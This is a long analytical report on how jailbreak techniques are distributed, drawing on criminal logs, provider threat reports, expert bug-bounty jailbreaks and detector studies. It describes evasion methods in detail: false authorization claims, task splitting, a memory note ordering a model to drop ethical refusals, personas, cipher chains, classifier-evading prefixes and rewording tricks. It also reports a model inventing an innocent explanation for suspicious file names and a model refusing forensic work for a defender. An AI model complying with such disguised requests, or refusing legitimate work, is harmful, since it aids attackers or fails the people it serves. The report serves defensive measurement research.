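One operator in the logs wanted to send test messages to tens of millions of e-mail addresses to find out which were active. The model objected that the recipients had never signed up and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". The operator argued about the law, but the model still objected. The operator then claimed that the addresses belonged to former users of the operator's own website, and the model wrote that "the ethical question evaporates". It also made up an innocent explanation for file names that suggested the addresses came from elsewhere. This is close to a controlled comparison, because the plan stayed the same and a single unverified claim changed the answer.

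Another user asked for tools to flood a network with traffic, supposedly to test protections on a home network. After some questions, the model built them. It began to object when the user's requests revealed a network of nearly 2,000 Android TVs. The user insisted that these were virtual machines, and the model kept objecting, but it had already supplied the basic tools. Because the same kind of claim succeeded early and failed later, a count of successes and failures would depend on whether the researcher treated the conversation as one attempt or several.

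Claims of permission also sometimes failed outright. When some would-be bug hunters asked the model to test a company's systems, it would not proceed without a link to the bounty programme or a written agreement. At other times, repeating the words "bug bounty" was enough to get its help.

A Russian-speaking fraud operator avoided repeating the claim by storing a note in the model's long-term memory. The note said that all targets were approved in advance and that the model should act without ethical refusals, and it applied to every later session. An analyst would therefore record one use of the technique if counting notes, but possibly hundreds if counting sessions.

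Attackers can also automate task splitting. Hephaestus, an attack toolkit that Talos examined, follows 15 numbered playbooks to divide a break-in among more than a dozen AI agents, each with a narrow job. No agent receives the whole plan, and the instructions use neutral language. Anyone who runs the toolkit reuses this division of work without having to devise it. The operators compromised a series of targets, mostly in Southeast Asia, and Talos found little or no evidence that the models resisted.

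A Spanish-speaking attacker met more resistance after giving an AI agent the persona of a criminal hacker called Alex and asking it to find flaws in small applications that run inside the messaging service Telegram. The model refused despite repeated attempts at persuasion, so the attacker switched to an uncensored model. In at least one case, the agent then copied an application's database, which held records of more than 1,300 users. The most damaging part of the operation therefore involved no jailbreak, because the uncensored model had no refusals to get around.

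### Fifteen cases from Anthropic

Anthropic's threat reports cover more kinds of attacker. The table below lists 15 cases in which they describe how someone got past or avoided the company's safeguards. The extortion case comes from Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025). The next case comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), and the law firm Paul, Weiss summarizes its pretext and number of targets. The other 13 come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026.

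| Actor | Technique | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Data extortionist | False authorization and false role (official security tester) | At least 17 organisations potentially affected |
| Chinese state-sponsored spies | False authorization and false role (security firm testing defences) | About 30 targets, some of them compromised |
| Iranian malware developer | Splitting into harmless-looking web-development jobs | Spying and phishing tools |
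| Weapons team in Yemen | Splitting; hidden purpose | Guidance software; a test rocket apparently failed |
| Chinese developer of torpedo defences | Splitting; false role (manufacturer in the US defence sector) | A technical proposal of more than 200 pages |
| Russian drone developers | Splitting | Drone-swarm software, tested in simulation |
| Chinese electronic-warfare researcher | Splitting | Targeting software with about 16 modules |
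| Chinese local security agencies | Role for the model (state intelligence analyst) | Daily briefings on dissidents |
| Chinese monitoring contractor | Role for the model (government analyst) | Automated briefings on critics and activists |
| Chinese dating-app studio | Role for the model (companion); hidden purpose | Fake personas talked to at least 25,000 people |
| Turkish election-manipulation firm | Neutral wording after refusals | A platform with about 1,000 fake accounts |
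| Russian propagandist in the Central African Republic | Neutral wording after objections | Continued scoring of staff by political loyalty |
| Platform serving virus researchers | Neutral wording; switching models | Claude's classifier blocked the original request; other models took refused prompts |
| Bird flu researcher | Switching to weaker Claude models | Limited, mostly clerical help |
| Chinese AI company Zhipu | Switching to models with weaker safeguards | Gave up on Fable, Anthropic's best-protected public model |

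Counting each technique once per case gives this distribution:

| Technique | Cases |
|---|---|
| Splitting the work | 5 |
| Neutral wording or a hidden purpose | 5 |
| False role claimed by the user | 3 |
| Role assigned to the model | 3 |
| Switching to a more permissive model | 3 |
| False authorization | 2 |

Ten of the 15 cases involve false authorization, a role or splitting. Even so, the cases are spread almost evenly across the six techniques, with an effective number of 5.4. The attackers' methods were simple, as in the Talos logs, and none of the 15 descriptions mentions a cipher or an encoding.

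These counts are uncertain. Three of the five splitting cases depend on a general statement Anthropic makes about four weapons programmes together. The company also doesn't say whether the analyst roles were needed to get past a refusal. Some users may have assigned them only to get the right style of report.

False authorization is probably more common than the table suggests. It suits hacking best, because companies regularly pay people to break into their systems. But none of the case studies in the 2026 report's cyber operations section explains what the attackers told Claude to make it cooperate. The two cases in the table come from 2025, when Anthropic did describe the pretext.

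The Iranian malware case provides a rare comparison of methods. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent when the user split the work across smaller sessions. Anthropic doesn't give a refusal rate for the split requests, so it is unknown how much splitting the work helped.

Splitting a job into harmless-looking requests also falls outside the taxonomies that worked well for contest entries. Damianakis and Psounis treat the arrangement of a conversation's turns as part of delivery and label each turn separately, so a split job would not show up in PIAtlas. The MLCommons scheme excludes multi-turn attacks. A study based on either scheme could miss one of the methods that real offenders use most.

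### One template, millions of requests

Some attackers have tested techniques systematically. In 2026, an AI company that wanted to train its own model on Claude's hidden reasoning sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different method of extracting it. The vast majority failed, but the company then used the successful methods in a larger campaign, according to Anthropic. Many of the 12,000 methods were presumably small variations, but the case shows how one attacker can add thousands of rarely used methods to a dataset, followed by a huge number of requests that use only a few methods.

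The software in Alibaba's campaign added the same prompt to every request, forcing Claude to write out its reasoning before answering. At its peak, the campaign generated nearly 3 million exchanges a day, more than all the attempts in LLMail-Inject and the two Gray Swan contests combined. If every exchange counted equally, this one template would dominate almost any dataset of attempts. These campaigns sought training data rather than forbidden answers, so they are jailbreaks only in the broad sense of getting past a safeguard.

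### Jailbreaks as products

Software can also let people use a jailbreak without learning one. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) describes research by the security company Cato Networks on a Russian-speaking criminal known as Trim. On 31 March 2026, Trim posted a tutorial on a Russian-language forum, giving six named methods for getting past Claude Opus's filters. By 21 June, Trim was advertising to the same audience a commercial tool that scanned websites for weaknesses and had the Claude jailbreaks built in.

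Two of the six methods resemble what Talos found in the logs. In one, the user began with harmless professional questions to seem like a legitimate auditor before making the malicious request. In the other, the user deleted the session after a refusal, blamed the interruption on a network failure and tried a softer version of the request. Trim claimed that this worked 90% of the time, but sellers of criminal tools have a reason to exaggerate. If the model kept refusing, the tutorial recommended using other companies' models.

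The finished tool combined two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5, with 14 ordinary scanning programs. Trim based the instructions for Claude on an alleged leak of Fable 5's system prompt. Trim offered free access to the first 50 testers, but Mascellino doesn't report how many people used the tool. If many customers used it, their scans would repeat the same few techniques, and a provider would see concentrated traffic even though few customers had chosen a technique themselves.

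Some prompts built for automation are complex. In 2026, Symantec set up a honeypot, a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service, and an attack program sent it a complete set of working instructions. Markovic (2026) reports in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* that the instructions presented reading passwords and configuration files as routine development work. They also told the model to act as a fictional companion devoted to the operator, to treat any refusal as a betrayal, and never to use words such as "illegal" in its code replies.

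In PIAtlas terms, this prompt combines at least social engineering, scenario framing and output coercion. It is more elaborate than most of the attacks in the Talos logs, perhaps because the program hijacked whatever model it found. An automated attack has to anticipate objections, whereas a person using a coding assistant can see a refusal and respond to it. The honeypot received more than 127,000 requests from outside, but most were attempts to find or log in to AI services, so the total doesn't show how many attackers use prompts like this one.

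### Thirteen disclosed injections

Damianakis and Psounis classified thirteen disclosed prompt injections, which are also mostly simple. None combines more than three classes, and the average is 1.9, the same as in the benchmark templates. All thirteen contain a direct instruction, and five also fake the source of their text. Social engineering, scenario framing and output coercion each appear in two incidents.

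EchoLeak, an attack that could steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without the user clicking anything, combined a pretext with an instruction worded to avoid a classifier. An attack on Slack's AI assistant used a fake error message. A plain instruction hidden in a source code comment could get GitHub Copilot to run the attacker's code, and one variant added invisible characters.

However, the thirteen incidents are weak evidence of what criminals do. Security researchers often find and disclose such flaws before anyone exploits them, so an incident on this list isn't necessarily a crime. Damianakis and Psounis also warn that their set is small and biased towards AI systems connected to other tools.

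### Which attackers are missing

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists the company's sources as detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information. A disguise that fools the detection tools may therefore never reach a report, which would make attackers look less inventive than they are. However, the choice of cases makes them look more inventive, because Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found, so repetitive attacks are less likely to appear.

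The Talos logs are better evidence that criminals rarely use encoding. The logs survived whether or not anyone detected a suspicious prompt, so they would still include encoded prompts that every classifier missed. They also include failures and cover several companies' models. Their main bias is towards people careless enough to expose their own files. More cautious attackers might use subtler methods, although Talos did find highly skilled operators in this group.

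*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) comes closest to providing a denominator. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned over a year for malicious cyber activity, and classifies 13,873 actions using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking techniques. It found that 69% of the actors used Claude to develop tools such as malware. These figures describe what attackers wanted from the model, not how they got it to comply. Even the category "defense evasion", which applies to 84% of the actors, refers to avoiding the victim's security software rather than Claude's safeguards.

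The 832 accounts are also only those whose activity Anthropic had enough detail to classify. Still, the study shows that a provider can count techniques across hundreds of offenders. A similar count of pretexts would show whether jailbreak attempts cluster in a few families much more directly than a collection of case studies does.

Weak safeguards may partly explain why these attackers use simple methods. Apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, the misuse Anthropic describes involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which have fewer protections than Fable or Mythos. Attackers who can succeed by claiming permission have no reason to learn the encoded attacks that expert testers use. They might adopt more complicated methods if such claims worked less often on every available model.

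### Is a false claim of permission a technique?

Suppose someone asks a model to test a server for weaknesses and says the owner has agreed. If the claim is false, the model is helping with a crime, but the text of the request is the same as it would be for ordinary security work. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that models are in a difficult position because they have to support people who do such work for a living.

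Even investigators with the full logs can't always tell an attacker from a legitimate security consultant. One Portuguese-speaking operator whom Talos studied kept test spreadsheets and had a report from a security company. Both suggested legitimate consulting, but the operator also had the model write a password-guessing program that tried about 1.9 million passwords. Talos doubted that all of the activity was authorized.

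One could therefore argue that the false claim isn't a jailbreak technique. The model understands the request and gives the answer an honest professional should get, but it can't check whether the claim is true, and training on disguised prompts can't solve that. Verifying the user is a more direct remedy, and Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic now sends riskier security work through a verification programme. Refusing everybody would also hurt defenders. Cisco Talos reports that in July 2026 a model refused to analyse forensic data for the AI company Hugging Face during a break-in.

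However, the claim meets PIAtlas's criteria for a technique because it is visible in the text and gives the model a reason to comply without changing what the user wants. The bulk-mail case shows that such a claim can get a model to help after it has objected. If a persona counts as a technique because it has that effect, it would be odd to exclude a lie that works equally well.

A useful test is whether the model should help if the claim were true. A security tester with a real contract should get help scanning the client's server, so a criminal who falsely claims to have one is exploiting the lack of identity checks. In the stored note, the fraud operator also told the model to drop ethical refusals altogether. No real contract would justify that, so that part of the note is a jailbreak even under a narrow definition.

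The choice of definition could change the apparent pattern of criminal attempts. If every false claim of permission counts, much of the activity in the Talos logs is social engineering, a single family. If only claims that fail this test count, many of the easiest successes drop out of the data, and splitting, personas and neutral wording make up more of what remains. A provider that simply searched its logs for claims of authorization would also count honest security testers as attackers.

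## What researchers and expert testers invent

Criminals mostly manage with simple methods, but researchers and professional testers keep producing new jailbreaks, often with names of their own. This seems to show that the tail of rare techniques keeps growing. The main argument against that reading is that new attacks mostly recombine old parts. It has three premises:

1. A short list of known mechanisms describes nearly every published attack.
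2. Most new attacks combine those mechanisms or vary their details.
3. Such combinations can still get past safeguards, so attackers have little need to invent anything else.

If all three are true, the growing list of named attacks reflects a few families with many variants. The evidence is good for the first two and mixed for the third.

### What published attacks have in common

The usual evidence for a short list of mechanisms is that taxonomists can fit published attacks into a few categories. Maple and colleagues built the MLCommons taxonomy from material published between 2015 and 2025, which they found through Google Scholar, three other academic databases and curated online lists of attacks. They revised their categories until every attack in the collection belonged to exactly one, and ended up with four families.

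However, they would have continued until everything fitted, so the perfect fit proves little. They also set aside prompts that mix several techniques with no dominant one, and those prompts matter most to an argument about recombination.

The taxonomy's prevalence values describe this same collection, not live attempts, so a cipher that appears in ten papers but that nobody uses would score higher than a pretext that appears in one paper and a million chats. The selection rules also affect the values, because the researchers accepted only English sources, gave priority to attacks with clear evidence of success, and added examples where a category seemed to have too few.

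*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) sorts attacks by the weakness they exploit. It uses the two failures of safety training from the 2023 paper *Jailbroken*, competing objectives and mismatched generalization, and adds only one more weakness, a general lack of robustness. Attacks that exploit at least two of these three go into a fourth category, "mixed attacks".

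### Finding a prompt and packaging a request

Some attacks are new only in how the attacker searches for the prompt. Suppose again that a user wants a model to reveal the murderer in a detective novel, and packages the question in a scene about a talkative librarian. With the same packaging, the user could write the scene once and send it, generate fifty random versions and keep whichever works, or have a second model revise the scene after every refusal.

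Many taxonomies mix the two. Damianakis and Psounis point out that the MLCommons families combine ways of constructing a prompt with automated search methods. *Jailbreak Foundry* keeps them apart by giving each of its 30 reproduced attacks one label for search and another for packaging. Counting the labels gives this table:

| Packaging | Single prompt | Random variants | Stored strategies | Feedback from the target | Total |
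|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story, role or document | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 11 |
| Disguised text | 7 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| Rewording | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Code or other formal structure | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Several disguises combined | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 16 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 30 |

Two of the five kinds of packaging account for 22 of the 30 attacks, or 73%. If the attacks were spread evenly, any two kinds would account for 40%. The effective number of kinds is about 3.4 out of five.

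The dates also support the recombination argument. The ten oldest attacks, from October 2023 to October 2024, already include stories, disguised text, rewording and formal structures. The next twenty add only one new kind of packaging, the combination of several disguises. But the researchers chose these labels after seeing all 30 attacks, so they could have made the categories broad enough to cover the later ones. They also left out attacks that require access to a model's internal calculations, which might have needed their own category.

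In the project, an average of 82.5% of the code behind each reproduced attack was common to all of them. This is weak evidence that the attacks share techniques, because the common code handles jobs such as formatting messages, retrying failed requests and keeping logs. It would be shared even if the attacks had no ideas in common.

An attack from an old family can still be effective. In the disguised-text group, GPT-5.1 gave forbidden answers 94% of the time to an attack that interleaves two tasks, and 0% of the time to one that replaces letters with numbers. A developer who had tested only the number substitution might have concluded that the model could handle disguised text.

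The search method also affects how many attempts a provider sees. A program that revises its prompt after each refusal may add dozens of attempts to the log, and if it keeps using stories, they all belong to the same family.

### Why papers overstate variety

Academic publishing favours novelty, so it is easier to publish a new method made by changing last year's prompt than a finding that the old prompt still works. Even a small change can be given a separate name. The 30 attacks in *Jailbreak Foundry* include four pairs of variants, each pair from a single paper. Counting each pair as one method leaves 26.

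Surveys also obscure how common each technique is. Maple and colleagues accepted a source only if it gave enough detail to identify a distinct kind of manipulation. This is sensible for a benchmark that has to cover many mechanisms, but it removes the repeated examples needed to measure popularity.

Differences in testing can also make a small change look important. When Maple and colleagues rebuilt published attacks, they sometimes couldn't reproduce the reported success rates. One reason is that some researchers count any reply that doesn't refuse as a success, while others require an answer that fulfils the harmful request. *Jailbreak Foundry* matched the original test conditions as closely as possible, but its success rates still differed from the published ones by an average of 5.7 percentage points, and in one case by 20. The differences went in both directions and nearly cancelled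 out, so the published rates don't seem to be systematically inflated. Even so, a success rate measured under one paper's conditions doesn't show that the paper's method beats older ones under other conditions.

Secrecy may partly offset this bias. Testers who find something new and dangerous have good reason to report it privately, so the public literature could underrepresent major discoveries relative to minor variations.

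### Twenty-eight jailbreaks from experts

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 28 jailbreaks collected by Anthropic, including some of the kind that experts normally report in private. Fifteen came from Anthropic's bug bounty and five from government testers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its US counterpart. The other eight came from papers and a post by the hacker Pliny.

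Nineteen of the 28 use ciphers to disguise text. The other nine rely on methods such as role play, injected instructions and machine-generated strings attached to the request. The researchers label each jailbreak with one or more of six mechanisms:

| Mechanism | Jailbreaks that use it |
|---|---|
| Encoding or cipher | 20 |
| Injected instructions | 12 |
| Disguised output | 8 |
| Persona | 7 |
| Machine-generated string | 2 |
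| Many invented examples | 1 |

(Encoding appears 20 times because one jailbreak outside the cipher group also encodes part of the exchange.)

Seventeen of the jailbreaks combine at least two mechanisms, and five of those combine three. Jailbreaks from the bug bounty and government testers combine mechanisms more often (14 of 20) than the rest (3 of 8). The six mechanisms occur in twelve different combinations. This fits the recombination argument, though the pattern is easy to find with six such broad labels.

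The ciphers all used the same technique, swapping one set of symbols for another. The prompts looked very different because testers replaced letters with runes, emoji, animal names and chess openings, among other things.

These counts don't show how often experts use each mechanism. Zhu and colleagues chose the jailbreaks to cover a broad range of realistic techniques, so a method that a hundred testers submitted might appear only once. Many of the jailbreaks also targeted the unusually strict safeguards against biological weapons.

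### How much capability survives

A jailbreak is of little use if it makes the model answer badly. To measure this effect, Zhu and colleagues applied each jailbreak to harmless science questions from five multiple-choice tests, mostly in biology. They tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score for each jailbreak and test, because a real attacker would also look for the best version.

Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when allowed to reason at maximum length. Even when jailbroken, Opus did better on all five tests than the older Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak.

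Much of the difference came from the models' ability to decode the ciphers. Opus 4.5 could decode four that Haiku 4.5 could not. As models improve, attackers can therefore use ciphers that would once have produced nonsense, so the number of workable variants grows even if nobody invents a new technique family.

Jailbreaks reduced accuracy more on questions that needed more reasoning. Across all the models, accuracy fell by 21.8% on the test with the hardest reasoning and by 12.0% on the one that relied most on recall. In a preliminary experiment with longer tasks that the model carried out as an agent, the average loss from a subset of the jailbreaks was 40%. A cipher that works for a factual question may therefore be much less useful for a long project.

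### Why experts turn to ciphers

An attacker who cared only about good answers would rarely choose a cipher. In models from Sonnet 4 onwards, role play and injected instructions typically reduce accuracy by less than a tenth, while complex ciphers reduce it much more. The most likely reason experts still use ciphers is that they have to get past classifiers as well as the model's own training.

A persona may get a model to answer a harmful request, but the request remains visible to any classifier that checks the conversation. A cipher can hide the request if the main model can decode it and the classifier doesn't recognize it. Eight of the 28 jailbreaks also disguise the reply, since another classifier may check it.

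This fits the evidence from other attackers. Contestants used far more obfuscation when a filter screened their text than when they faced only the model, and Talos found no sophisticated encoding among criminals, most of whom could get help by claiming permission. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about UK AISI's tests, Davies argues that attacks become more sophisticated as defences improve. Testers needed about five hours to get past safeguards against biological misuse, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content.

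Ciphers are not a reliable solution, however. Zhu and colleagues also sent 25 harmful biology requests through each jailbreak and checked how many exchanges Anthropic's current classifier failed to block. They did this for three models that the company protects with such classifiers:

| Jailbreak | Exchanges not blocked | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking | 92–100% | Less than 5% |
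| Fake government safety drill | 84% on two of the models | 10–14% |
| Complex ciphers, such as one hidden in number sequences | 52–92% | About a third |
| Most of the others | Close to 0% | Varied |

Most of these jailbreaks no longer work against the newest defences, so the collection is partly a record of what experts tried before Anthropic improved its classifiers. The best of them, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, doesn't use a cipher.

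### How one family produces thousands of variants

MLCommons (2026) notes that each attack mechanism can take many surface forms. Ciphers show how quickly the number grows. Suppose an attacker knows 20 simple ways to transform a text, such as writing it backwards or replacing its letters with numbers. The attacker can use one of them, or apply two or three in a row. If the order matters and no step repeats, the number of possible chains is:

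20 + (20 × 19) + (20 × 19 × 18) = 7,240

Adding one more transformation, even a simple one, raises the total by 1,181 variants to 8,421. Some steps also have their own settings. For example, a cipher that replaces each of the 26 letters with a different symbol from a set of 26 can assign the symbols in about 4 × 10²⁶ ways.

Many of these variants would be useless, because some chains produce the same text as others and the model may fail to decode the longer ones. Zhu and colleagues found that jailbreaks that added more text to the prompt generally reduced the models' accuracy more (a rank correlation of 0.69). Even so, an attacker could send a different variant every time for years.

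All 7,240 chains would still belong to the obfuscation class in PIAtlas. The existence of many variants is therefore not evidence of many ideas, though the variants can defeat a filter that looks for specific text.

Combining families further multiplies the number of possible jailbreaks. Zhu and colleagues applied each cipher jailbreak in two steps, first encoding the question and then placing it in a template. An attacker could in principle change either the cipher or the template and keep the other.

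### Do combinations of old parts still work?

The research organisation FAR.AI ran the largest direct test. According to The Cognitive Revolution's podcast page *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's researchers collected public jailbreaks, added a few of their own and combined them into about 1,500 composite attacks. They chose some combinations at random and let an expert steer others towards techniques that seemed promising.

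Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each had large numbers of universal jailbreaks, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the whole set. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes hundreds of reliable jailbreaks against the two weaker models, covering weapons and cyberattacks. Recombining mostly public techniques is therefore enough to break some leading models, though it did not break the best defended ones, at least in this form and number.

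Hundreds of the successful attacks could also exploit the same few weaknesses, because composites built from one pool share many components. To find out, researchers would have to remove one component at a time and see which attacks stopped working.

The two stronger models are also vulnerable. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. A working attack can therefore exist even if a search through 1,500 combinations doesn't find one.

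In July 2026, an independent researcher announced another universal jailbreak but withheld the prompt to prevent misuse. By the researcher's account, it combines claims of authority, a fictional setting, a persona and a structured format, all of which earlier work had described. The nine most vulnerable of the 23 models tested reportedly gave fully harmful answers to at least 84% of 179 requests, while Anthropic's recent models gave none.

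This would be a case of recombination, but outsiders can't examine the prompt, so the claim that it contains no new technique rests on the researcher's description. The researcher also says the prompt began as a tool for generating synthetic training data and that its overlap with published attacks became clear only later, which suggests that people can arrive at the same techniques without copying one another.

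### An attack that a machine searched for

Boundary Point Jailbreaking is the best counterexample to the idea that attackers need only recombine known techniques. It automatically searches for a prefix that keeps the classifier from blocking a request, and the only feedback it needs is whether the system blocked each attempt. UK AISI believes it is the first automated attack to succeed against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. In more than 3,700 hours of earlier human testing, only one attack had fully succeeded against them.

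The method also largely avoids the drop in answer quality that disguising a request usually causes. The string changes how the classifier judges the request but leaves the request readable, so the main model can ignore the string and answer normally. Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning lost only 2% of its accuracy. Zhu and colleagues found no sign that strings better at fooling the classifier made the answers worse.

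Whether this is a new family depends on whether one classifies attacks by packaging or by search method. The packaging dates back to at least 2023, when researchers published machine-generated strings that jailbreak models. Zhu and colleagues give both kinds the same label, and the MLCommons taxonomy of February 2026 has a category for strings found by automated search. But the search method is new, and it succeeded where thousands of hours of human effort had mostly failed. The recombination argument therefore applies better to how attackers package a request than to how they find a prompt that works.

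Defenders can't dismiss an attack just because its technique is familiar, but concentration is measured by technique. Zhu and colleagues found 135 usable strings in one run of their search, all using a technique known since 2023.

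## What happens after a common technique is blocked

The popularity of a technique depends partly on the safeguards in place when somebody counts it. If a provider blocks the technique, attackers may move to something else, which is called displacement. An attacker whose usual template no longer works has four options:

- reword the template
- switch to another technique
- take the request to another model or account
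- give up

Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 jailbreak attempts a day, 600 of which use a persona, and one in ten succeeds whatever the technique. A new filter blocks every attempt that uses a persona. If the people behind those 600 attempts give up, daily successes fall from 100 to 40, but if they all switch to other techniques that work one time in ten, there are still 100 successes a day. Personas made up 60% of attempts before the filter in both cases, so that share alone isn't enough to predict how much the filter will help.

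### The November 2023 update

On 6 November 2023, OpenAI released a version of GPT-3.5 that resisted most of the jailbreaks then circulating on forums. Shen and colleagues ran the same prompts and 390 forbidden questions on this version and two earlier ones. The table gives the average success rates.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Bare questions | 55 prompts from large communities | 129 prompts from other communities |
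|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 64.4% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 61.4% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 16.2% |

Of the 55 popular prompts, 39 (70.9%) now worked less than 10% of the time. A user who pasted in a popular prompt was only a quarter as likely to get an answer as one who asked the question directly. The model answered direct questions as often as before, so OpenAI had not simply made it more cautious about the subjects. The model also refused harmless questions, such as the sum of 1 and 1, when the researchers asked them with the failed prompts. They concluded that OpenAI had probably added an undisclosed safeguard that detected the jailbreak prompts themselves.

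After the update, the popular prompts lost 85% of their former success rate and the obscure ones lost 75%. The popular prompts had been slightly more effective than the obscure ones and became slightly less effective. Three obscure prompts, two from Discord and one from the website FlowGPT, still worked more than 80% of the time. One would expect this pattern if OpenAI had built the safeguard from widely shared templates, but the safeguard must have covered more than a short list of well-known prompts, because it also stopped most of the obscure ones.

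### Small changes revived many prompts

Shen and colleagues then tested whether attackers could get around the new safeguard by rewording their prompts. The researchers added random typos to the prompts, translated them into Chinese and back, or had a language model rewrite them.

| Change to the prompt | Average success rate | Success rate of the most effective prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3% | 47.7% |
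| Errors in 1% of words | 26.9% | 51.7% |
| Errors in 5% of words | 38.8% | 77.8% |
| Errors in 10% of words | 27.9% | 85.7% |
| Translation into Chinese and back | 34.4% | 60.0% |
| Rewriting by a model, first instruction | 37.6% | 68.7% |
| Rewriting by a model, second instruction | 35.9% | 71.4% |

On average, fewer than ten rewrites were enough to outperform the unaltered prompt, and fewer than four were enough for the most effective prompts. A program can make such changes in seconds, so the safeguard did little to stop anyone willing to alter a very good template.

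For the average prompt, rewording was much less useful. Even the best method reached only 38.8%, well below the 68.5% of March and slightly below the rate for bare questions. Rewording removed the penalty for using a recognizable template but did not restore the template's advantage. These averages include subjects such as political lobbying, on which the model answered most bare questions anyway. A reworded template may still have helped with subjects that the model normally refused, but the published rewording results are not broken down by subject.

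### What users did after updates and refusals

The researchers did this rewording themselves, so the test shows what attackers could have done. The forum posts give some evidence of what they actually did. The community built around the original DAN prompt stopped spreading after 11 October 2023, and Shen and colleagues suggest that continued patching may have been the reason. The November update came nearly four weeks later, so it can't have been the cause. In six of the eleven large communities, the last prompt appeared before the update. The other five continued after it, two of them until mid-December, close to the end of the data.

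Posted jailbreaks were longest in June, September and November 2023, the months when OpenAI released updated models. Users may have been adding text to get past the new versions. However, three matching months are weak evidence, and longer prompts were not clearly more effective in the tests.

Users in chat logs showed little reaction to model updates. Creo and colleagues found that the models' replies in WildChat became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way, which they attribute to updates of the underlying models. Users' messages remained about as toxic and complex as before, so there was no visible escalation and no sign that the users who wrote toxic messages had left in large numbers. But these measures would not detect a user who replaced one persona with another of similar length and tone.

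The best evidence on how users react to a single refusal comes from people who ask chatbots for stories. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues, 2026) linked edited versions of the same story request in WildChat, even when the user had opened a new conversation. When the model refused a sensitive request, the user's next version was the same text, sent again within two hours, 17% of the time, compared with 8% after a reply that was not a refusal.

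About 36% of these repeats got past the refusal. Among users who tried both, repeats worked 28% of the time in a new conversation and 7% in the same one. An attacker may therefore not need to reword a refused prompt. However, these users faced individual refusals rather than a new safeguard that blocked their template every time. Many wanted sexual stories, and people seeking help with malware may behave differently.

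Deshmukh and colleagues also found that 83.1% of first jailbreaks appeared in the earliest version of a request. They conclude that users typically plan a jailbreak in advance instead of turning to one after a refusal. The method probably overstates this share because it links requests by comparing roughly their first 300 words. If a user responded to a refusal by pasting a long template in front of the request, the revised request would probably look like the start of a new story.

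### How quickly a detector goes out of date

Jailbreaks change even when nobody is reacting to a particular filter, because users keep posting and promoting new templates. *JailbreaksOverTime* measures how this affects a detector, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. About 900 of the jailbreaks are forum posts collected by Shen and colleagues, which the researchers checked and relabelled. They simulated the other 3,000 from votes on the website JailbreakChat:

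1. They took the vote counts for 76 templates from 188 archived copies of the site and estimated the counts for the days in between.
2. They treated each template as new on the day its net votes peaked.
3. For each day, they drew ten jailbreaks at random. Half the time, a template's chance of selection depended on its total net votes, to imitate a novice who copies what is popular. Otherwise it depended on how fast its votes were rising, to imitate an experienced user who follows trends.
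4. They inserted a different harmful request into each jailbreak.

A detector trained on the first month of data initially missed 0.2% of jailbreaks, but nine months later it missed 5.5%. The researchers also retrained a version of it every week, using its own earlier predictions as labels. When both versions were set to wrongly flag one harmless prompt in a thousand, the original missed 4.2% of jailbreaks over the whole period and the retrained one missed 0.3%. Having people label all the new data would have done no better.

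Retraining only worked when the detector started with enough labelled data. A detector that started with one week of labelled data instead of a month, and was retrained monthly, did hardly better than one that was never retrained.

The slow decline suggests that the new templates had much in common with the old ones, as expected if jailbreakers draw on a few technique families. However, the simulation partly guarantees this result. It draws 3,000 attempts from 76 templates, or about 40 from each, and keeps using a template with many accumulated votes even if it no longer works. The researchers also assume that attackers don't know about the detector or don't try to evade it. The experiment therefore measures how fast the popular jailbreaks change, but provides little evidence about how attackers respond to being blocked.

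The retrained detector caught only 9% and 12% of prompts from two automated attacks that were absent from its training data. A second system, which ignores the prompt's wording, caught 40% and 59%. When a reply looks harmful, this system extracts the prompt's template, inserts ten other forbidden requests and checks whether the model answers those too. It made more mistakes on ordinary jailbreaks than the detector did, so the researchers recommend using it to discover new techniques rather than to replace the detector.

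### Blocking a family from a few examples

A provider that has seen one version of an attack can make its filter harder to evade by rewording if it trains the filter on many versions. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rapid Response* on six known jailbreak strategies. A language model took one successful example of each strategy and wrote up to 1,000 imitations of it, using other harmful requests. The researchers then trained an input classifier on these imitations.

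The classifier reduced the success rate of the original attacks by 99.6% and that of variants it had not seen by 93.6%. For ciphers, for example, it learned from messages in a simple letter-shifting cipher or numerical character codes, and the unseen variant used Morse code. Much of the improvement came from the imitations, since attacks still succeeded about 12% of the time without them, compared with 1.3% with the full set.

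Another defence, which searched prompts for telltale text patterns, also did well against the original attacks but lost much more of its effectiveness on the variants. This difference matters for displacement because attackers can respond to a filter tied to particular wording by rewording their prompts, but may have to find another technique if the filter detects the wider family.

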